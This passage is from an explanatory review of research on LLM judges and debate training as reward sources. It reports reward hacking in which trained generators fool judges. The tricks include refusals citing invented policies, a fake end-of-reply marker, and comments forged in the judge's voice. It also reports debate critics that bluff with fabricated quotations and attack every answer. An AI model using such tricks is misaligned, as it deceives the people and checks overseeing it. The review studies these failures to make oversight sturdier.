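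The size of the effect depends on how often the generator is wrong, because the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason step by step, the model solved about 84% of the problems before training, and the gap after training was only about nine percentage points.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found that the judge could reject most of these wrong answers if it worked in a different order. One prompt told it to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Another required it to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the generator's answer only if they matched. That reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%. The same model was the judge in both cases, and it could see the generator's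 answer throughout.

If a judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so if it had solved them independently as a judge, it should have been fooled on at most about 7%. The actual rate of 71.9% shows that the first prompt did not make it solve the problems independently, and that the answer it was shown influenced its verdict. For example, if the right answer is 18 and the generator gives 24 with tidy working, a judge that checks the working may be persuaded by it, while a judge that has already written 18 has to reject 24.

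Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward therefore prevented the hacking, but it hardly changed the generator's accuracy in mathematics.

This experiment's setup favours the method, because the judge could reason and the generator could not. On programming problems, Zhou had each judge choose among 16 programs and measured how far its acceptance rate exceeded the share of chosen programs that worked. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

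In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same weakness in a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs in batches of eight, and a search kept the two highest-scoring programs as the starting point for the next batch. Half of the score came from a set of tests and half from the judge's verdict. A separate set of tests, not used in the search, served as the gold check.

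In one task, a program had to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. With a standard judging prompt, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning code merged 1–2 with 3–4, although those ranges don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for giving it a perfect score. When the judge had to commit to its own program first, no faulty program scored 0.8 or higher in either run.

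In another task, which involved reading durations from text, committing first raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, so the search could earn a high score by reproducing the judge's mistake.

Gozel also asked each judge to solve each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the range task only once, so committing first might have failed there too if the judge had committed to a wrong solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and in a separate search with the standard prompt, only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. Whether a second judge can do the task can matter more than its size or general ability.

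### Deceiving judges that reason

Many requests, such as those for essays, have no single correct answer for a judge to commit to. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied judges for such requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained generators against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. Because gpt-oss-120b is also a learned judge, its scores don't establish the truth, although the paper calls it a gold standard.

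When the smaller judges scored without reasoning, the generators eventually received nearly the maximum reward from them, while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. This failure to transfer exposed the reward hacking. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. A test based on transfer would have counted this as a real improvement.

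The outputs were useless. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a generator based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a made-up policy against writing essays. It then added a false end-of-reply marker, a note praising the refusal, and the text of the policy. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

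The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from a baseline model, the generator scored 89.6% in creative writing, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, many of them about programming or mathematics, the generator scored only 39.1%. Another generator, trained with a judge that compared pairs of replies, used a related strategy that included made-up requirements. It scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

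On the hard prompts, the benchmark's instructions required GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. It was still fooled, probably because its verdict did not have to depend on whether the answers matched. Zhou's method combines an early commitment with a strict rule for acceptance, but nobody has yet shown how to apply such a rule to an essay.

The transfer to gpt-oss-120b depended on how the smaller judges were trained. Most had first trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge without that reasoning. Its scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b's almost as well (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but generators trained against it did not earn high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The successful generators had in effect trained against an imitation of the model that later judged them. This doesn't directly explain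 their success against GPT-4.1, though that model also comes from OpenAI.

### Patterns that people do not use

An output that fools several judges may show something real or exploit a fault they share. Work on image classifiers suggests a third possibility. An adversarial example may contain a pattern that predicts the label in ordinary images but that people don't notice or use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls such patterns non-robust features.

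In their definition, a feature f assigns a number to each image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.1 in photographs of cats and −0.1 in photographs of dogs. The texture is useful because y · f(x) averages 0.1 for both. But if the permitted changes let an attacker shift the texture by 0.3 in either direction, the attacker can lower that average to −0.2, and the texture then indicates the wrong animal.

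To find out whether classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They took each training image, such as a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

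The new classifier did much better on real cats than it would have if adversarial changes only exploited flaws in the first classifier. In that case, it should have learned almost nothing useful about them.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
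| Altered towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The bottom row is the stricter test. If every altered dog is labelled "cat", a new classifier that learns to recognise dogs by their visible shape will call real dogs cats. To classify ordinary photographs correctly, it has to learn from the faint changes despite the visible shapes.

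This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since separately trained classifiers learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered images. Adversarial examples from the original classifier most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those images.

One objection is that some visible information might have leaked into the images with random targets. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

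Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. New classifiers learn almost nothing from these examples, so some adversarial examples are faults of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say only that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial examples, the new classifiers reached 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. With examples designed not to transfer, they reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. Random crops, rotations and colour changes also returned about 86% of the non-transferring examples to their original class, compared with about 5% of the ordinary ones.

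Crawford and colleagues then used transfer to sort adversarial examples into the two types. They trained four more copies of each network from different starting weights and measured how much an adversarial change affected the copies' average prediction. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of the successful attacks had little effect on the copies, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. They caution that there is probably no sharp line between the two types and that the method may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

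In these experiments, transfer helps separate one network's quirks from patterns in the data. The pattern is real in that it predicts labels across the dataset, but the classifiers are still wrong about the altered image, which shows a dog. The test photographs also come from the same collection as the training photographs, so the pattern could be an accident of how somebody assembled it.

Some of these patterns seem to be visible to people who look for them, which qualifies the claim that people don't use them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They scored well above chance on most of the images, though predicting a machine's answer is not the same as naming the object.

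Something similar may explain Zhou's results. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were short and cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. If clean working usually accompanies a right answer, judges trained on similar text could all learn to trust it. Clean working would then stop being a good sign once a generator learned to produce it for every answer. Zhou did not test this explanation.

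### Images that make models disagree

In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte propose looking for disagreement instead of transfer to find out which of several neural networks best matches human vision. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it until two networks classify it differently, then ask people what they see. If one network calls the image a 3 and the other a 7, a person can't agree with both, so their answer counts against at least one network, and against both if they see neither digit.

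The search needs no correct labels because it only has to make the networks disagree. This resembles rewarding a question-writer for disagreement among solvers, but the human observers add an outside check. They suit this task because the aim is to model what people see. For a mathematics problem, the check would have to be a worked solution.

Like any search for disagreement, the method can't find a mistake that both networks share. Adding a network trained on different data or in a different way makes it less likely that they all share a mistake.

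### What agreement between related judges is worth

Zhou's figures give a rough idea of how little a unanimous verdict can mean. After training, about 20% of the answers were right, and the panel accepted 64% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were right was therefore

(0.20 × 0.64) / (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.55) ≈ 0.23

Approval from models from three different companies raised the chance that an answer was right only from 20% to 23%. The same calculation gives 31% before training, so optimising against one judge made the whole panel's approval less informative.

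Testing an output on several judges can rule out some explanations for why it fools them. If it fools copies of a judge trained from different starting weights, those weights are probably not the cause. The cause could still be the training data, the design of the network or the instructions, because the copies share all of these. Judges from different companies have less in common, but they may have learned from much of the same text, or from one another's outputs.

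A failure to transfer is often more informative, as it was when gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, but it can also mislead. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 35% of the right answers in Zhou's mathematics experiment, so a correct answer could easily fail the test. On programming problems, whether a wrong program transferred to this judge depended mainly on the wording of the prompt. It accepted none of the wrong programs under a strict prompt and 92% of them under a more balanced one.

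A single judge that works out the answer independently can be more useful than a panel. When Qwen3-4B solved the mathematics problems without seeing the generator's answers, it accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. If 20% of the generator's answers are again right, an answer that passes this check has about a 96% chance of being right.

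## Does an opponent protect the judge during training?

A judge is hard to fool about a problem it can solve itself. Debate is meant for harder problems, but the proofs in its favour assume that the judge is reliable about small claims. If it isn't, a model trained to win debates may do better by exploiting the judge than by finding real errors.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but the debaters had not been trained to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win, which raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no clear gain.

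Experiments in 2026 let the judge see the whole problem, and some of them measured whether the debaters' own answers improved.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The model wrote a solution as Alice, then wrote a critique of it as Bob. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was right.

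The judge voted eight times on each debate, and Alice and Bob each earned a reward equal to their share of the votes. Six votes for Alice, for example, gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards.

The judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

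Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. One used the judge's verdict with no opponent, and the other rewarded answers that matched the known solutions. The debate runs used the known solutions only to check the results.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
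| Known solutions | 77.3% | 1 |

The share of the gap that debate closed is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

This 45% depends on a single run with known solutions. The share would have been 57% if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

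They consider what happens after accuracy peaks more important. Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob as the opponent, accuracy levelled off near its highest point. On a task with no known solutions, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near the peak is much safer than one that depends on stopping at the right moment.

Debate also trained more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Some of the delay before things went wrong could come from this slower training rather than from Bob's critiques.

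### Measuring the judge

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

M = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

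Suppose Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | Alice's average reward | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 63 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Fooled by Alice | 70 | 24 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Fooled by Bob | 21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling correlation as their sign of reward hacking, and it falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. It could also fall without reward hacking, if Alice stopped making obvious mistakes and left only subtle ones for the judge to catch. That explanation doesn't fit the runs without an opponent, where the correlation fell steadily and Alice's accuracy eventually fell too. Under debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer.

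### What Alice and Bob learned

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge or by Bob, who was not taking part. About 90% of the solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. Alice also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

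In one printed example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 is always typed next, counted the ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain, and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are done, so the correct answer is 704. The real judge accepted Alice's solution, which included invented comments saying that Bob had found no flaws and that the judge found the argument easy to follow.

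With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these tricks, but still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, which often convinced the judge. Bob also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes.

Bob's default instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Agreeing with a right answer helps Alice win all the votes, which leaves Bob with nothing. Prompting Bob instead to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour.

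In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters little. They use only Alice's first response once the model is deployed, so they see Bob as a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. But they were unhappy that, alongside real criticism, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

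### Why the critic needed a word limit

All the successful debate runs limited Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further the critique went over the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques became much longer, Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, and Bob had learned to exploit that.

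If Bob wins nearly every time, Alice earns almost the same reward for right and wrong answers, so training no longer favours the right ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play. Bob can tailor a critique to Alice's solution, so the solution has to survive any critique Bob might write.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them, which substantially qualifies their main result. An opponent protected the judge only when it had a word limit. However, the limit may not leave Bob room to explain a subtle error. With the 150-word limit, Bob was more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

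Even without knowing any of the true answers, designers could notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but a critic that wins a plausible share of debates with bad arguments would be harder to notice.

Other ways of protecting the judge failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, Alice began exploiting the judge sooner. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy decline faster.

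### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem on its own. Without an opponent, Alice quickly exploited this judge. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice answer the critique helped more. With that extra turn, Alice's accuracy nearly matched its level with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra turn did not help when the judge was the normal one.

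The arguments were poor. When Alice could not reply, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the weak judge. When Alice could reply, the replies used capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, and Alice's first answers improved.

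In another test, Alice had instructions to give a convincing wrong answer. At first Alice complied, sometimes so clumsily that its solution mentioned the plan to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to that of normal runs. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

They also told Bob to lead the weak judge to the wrong verdict. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge did worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

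Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because an instruction is easier to override than a goal that a model has learned in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They hope to prevent this by starting debate training before a model is inclined to collude.

### Knowing the truth and getting the judge to believe it

Bob's reward stopped rising early in training. To find out whether Bob could have done better, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice's model and trained Bob with the known solutions. Bob learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct label.

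A critic can therefore recognise an error and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Bob's task was also harder than usual because it included defending Alice's correct answers. The result suggests a limit on what better critics can achieve with the same judge.

Learning to fool the judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on known solutions did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to exploit one weakness in a judge on many questions, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, a few exploitable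 problems could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

### A critic that attacked everything

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment from 2026 that had a more troubling result. Its debaters, copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, also argued over competition mathematics. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, and with a weak judge it rose further than it did without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

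The critic had learned to condemn every proposal, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. In longer debates, it sometimes first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave much to learn | Largely mastered before training |
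| Maximum length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |
| Who spoke last | Bob, or Alice in the longer version | The critic |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose throughout |
| Judge | Stayed reliable for much longer than without an opponent | Rejected more and more right answers |

The Qwen team blames the rules of the game. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the proposal, had no incentive to be honest, and spoke last. The team's suggested remedies include penalising a critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

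Kenton and colleagues point instead to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly, so they think the other team had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model could still improve at both solving mathematics problems and critiquing solutions.

The rules can't be the whole explanation, because in the main Gemini experiment Bob also earned reward only for rejections and spoke last. The length of the critiques may matter more than either team's explanation implies. Without a word limit, the Gemini critic dominated the game much as the Qwen critic did, and the Qwen critic's critiques could be several times as long as Bob's. Nobody has run both experiments with the same limit. The Qwen results also come from a single random seed, so another run might go differently.

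A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose 70% of proposals are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so 87% of its verdicts are correct. After the critic learns to attack every proposal, the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct 48% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right answer is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the proposer still does best by being right.

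A harsh judge may do little harm if people will use only the proposer's answers, as long as it is still harsher on wrong answers than on right ones. But if people also plan to rely on the judge's verdicts, a training run that produces such a judge has failed.

### Does the critic need to be optimised?

Supporters of debate expect a critic with an incentive to win to be more useful than one that merely follows instructions. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tested this without training any models. For each question it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A judge model scored every combination. The researchers could then strengthen either side by choosing its best-scoring outputs from a larger sample. For each question, the full procedure took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost around $500 with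 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, the ideal proposer chooses the solution that holds up best against its most damaging critique:

max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)]

Suppose solution A scores 0.9 with no critique, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 after three different critiques. Solution B scores 0.8 with no critique, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 after three. Without a critic, the proposer picks A. It picks B if it compares scores after the most damaging critiques (0.5 to 0.1), and also if it compares average scores across the critiques (0.60 to 0.43). In this case a critic helps, but making the critic stronger doesn't change the proposer's choice.

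Arcadia Alignment found much the same on 28 questions from programming contests, grid puzzles and formal proofs. With no critic, picking the programs that the judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, a sign of over-optimisation. Adding a critic that only followed a prompt reversed this. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques then barely changed average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Replies to the critic helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better.

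A follow-up found that a score averaged over several critiques was much more reliable than a score from one, while picking the harshest critique added little in most settings.

Stronger critiques helped on some questions, usually when the critic found an input on which a program failed. One published example concerns a random walk along three points in a row, starting in the middle. The program's formula implied that visiting both ends takes 6 steps on average. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after a weak critique that supported this figure, and no chance after a stronger critique that put the figure at 4. The true figure is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge therefore correctly rejected the program, but on the basis of a wrong calculation.

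These results conflict with preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, in which a frozen critic did no better than having no opponent. The results may differ because of how long the proposer has to adapt. Training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every question, which a search over a few solutions to one question can't do. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a stronger critic might start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one. Arcadia's debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics often listed several false objections before finding a real flaw, which could make the judge distrust them.

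### When a judge can use a critique

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critique is useful to the judge. They didn't train any models either. A strong model answered a question, a second copy of it said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. They compared this with a set-up in which the strong model defended its answer without a critic.

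They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the matter themselves rather than summarising what the debaters wrote.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
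|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In these three pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the answer. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

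Where debate helped, it mainly led the judge to endorse fewer wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer right answers, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the generator to repeat it.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later exchanges changed few verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues had found something similar in 2024. Their judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% when it read speeches for both sides by models that never saw each other's arguments. Reading a case for each answer helped the judge, but there was little sign that the rebuttals did.

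Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, with the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, although the transcript reviews had suggested that this judge nearly always checked. Questions that mislead the critic are probably also harder for the judge, which could account for part of the difference in recall.

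They also added mathematics problems. With the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.75 after a debate, 0.68 after reading a one-sided defence, and 0.75 when it saw only the answer. Debate avoided the harm done by the one-sided defence, but it did not improve on showing the judge only the answer.

Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, objected that a critic free to agree is a grading aid, not an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. Their results bear on whether a judge can use good criticism, but not on whether a critic trained to win will keep providing it.

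### Tasks without a known answer

The judge's accuracy and the proposer's accuracy are separate outcomes in these experiments. Compared with training without an opponent, Kenton and colleagues improved both, the Qwen team improved the proposals while the judge got worse, and Elasky and colleagues measured only the judge. It is hard to interpret a report that debate "works" without knowing which of the two improved.

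The evidence from 2026 also comes entirely from mathematics, programming, proofs and puzzles. The researchers needed answers they could check to detect the exploitation, but debate is meant for tasks without such answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on questions of judgement.

Even in mathematics, the set-up differed from the theory, in which the judge only has to settle one small disputed claim. Here the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not on the reasoning. That answer could still be right if Bob exposed a faulty step, so the judge might have to solve the problem to be sure.

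For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models and using a more powerful judge, which takes no part in the training, as a substitute for the correct answers. That would catch some failures, but not ones like the made-up policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b.

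## Does retraining the judge remove its weaknesses?

Google DeepMind's debate experiment did not retrain the judge, so a trick that fooled it once could keep fooling it. Designers can collect the outputs that fooled a judge, label them correctly and train the judge on them. Its weaknesses should gradually disappear if it learns a general lesson from each batch. But if it only learns to reject outputs like those in the batch, the generator will find other ways to fool it, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked one empty pattern with a rule.

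### The ideal case

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, built a whole training method on this loop. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator G turns random noise z into an image. A discriminator D, which acts as the judge, estimates the probability that an image x came from a collection of real ones. The two train together on

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

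The discriminator raises this total by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. The generator lowers it by making images that the discriminator takes for real. Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

If one kind of image makes up 3% of the real collection and 1% of the generator's output, D* is 0.75 for that kind, and the generator gains by making more of it. Once the two distributions match, D* is ½ for every image and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both models have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and small updates change the generator's distribution directly.

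Practical training adjusts network weights instead, and it often fails to settle on the correct solution. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) shows why with a generator that outputs a single number, which should be 0, and a discriminator that multiplies its input by a single weight. When the generator reaches 0, the discriminator's weight still pushes it in the same direction, so it overshoots. The weight then changes sign and pushes the generator back, and the generator keeps moving back and forth past 0 without settling there.

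A GAN can also lose variety, because the generator may succeed by moving all its images just past the discriminator's dividing line. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by having the discriminator compare each generated image with a real one, and penalising it for reacting sharply to small changes in either. On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, their generator produced all 1,000, compared with 693 for the original objective with the same penalties. When they applied the penalty only to real images, training broke down under both objectives. They proved that training converges, but the proof covers only training that starts close to the solution.

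A discriminator can be reduced to guessing even when the imitation is imperfect. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a finite mixture of generators can keep the discriminator from doing much better than guessing, so the discriminator may have reached the limit of its capacity.

GANs have a great advantage over most of the systems in dispute because the source of each image is known, so every new label is correct and needs no extra work.

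### Image classifiers and Go programs

Correct labels are also easy to get for adversarial images, since a slightly altered 3 is still a 3. In the early experiment on handwritten digits, retraining on such images prevented most of the errors without reducing accuracy on ordinary digits. On other tasks, making a classifier resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it has to stop using faint patterns that are helpful but easy for an attacker to reverse.

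Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose the board game Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* partly because it has no such basic trade-off. A Go program plays rather than judges, but the loop is the same, in that an attacker trains against a frozen program and then the program trains against the attacker. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats it by luring it into forming a ring of stones that it fails to protect. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to its training, and the program became immune to the original attacker. After further training, the attacker beat it again with a slightly different version of the ring.

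Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the latest attacker and the rest were against itself. The program soon beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, and the final version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. They then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games against the final program, even with the program's search set well above the level needed for superhuman play. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

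The new attacker also relied on a ring. Human players see only minor differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against. After nine rounds of retraining, the program could handle many particular rings but had not learned to recognize the danger of rings in general.

The defence did help when the final program searched more deeply before each move. The program was then harder to beat, and the new attacker became less effective. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of its games when the program searched 128 times as much.

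A weak attacker can also make a defence look strong. In three of the nine rounds in these experiments, the attacker did poorly against the program it was training to beat. The attacker from the ninth round later beat all three programs. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier attackers had got stuck and the three programs were no more robust than the final program.

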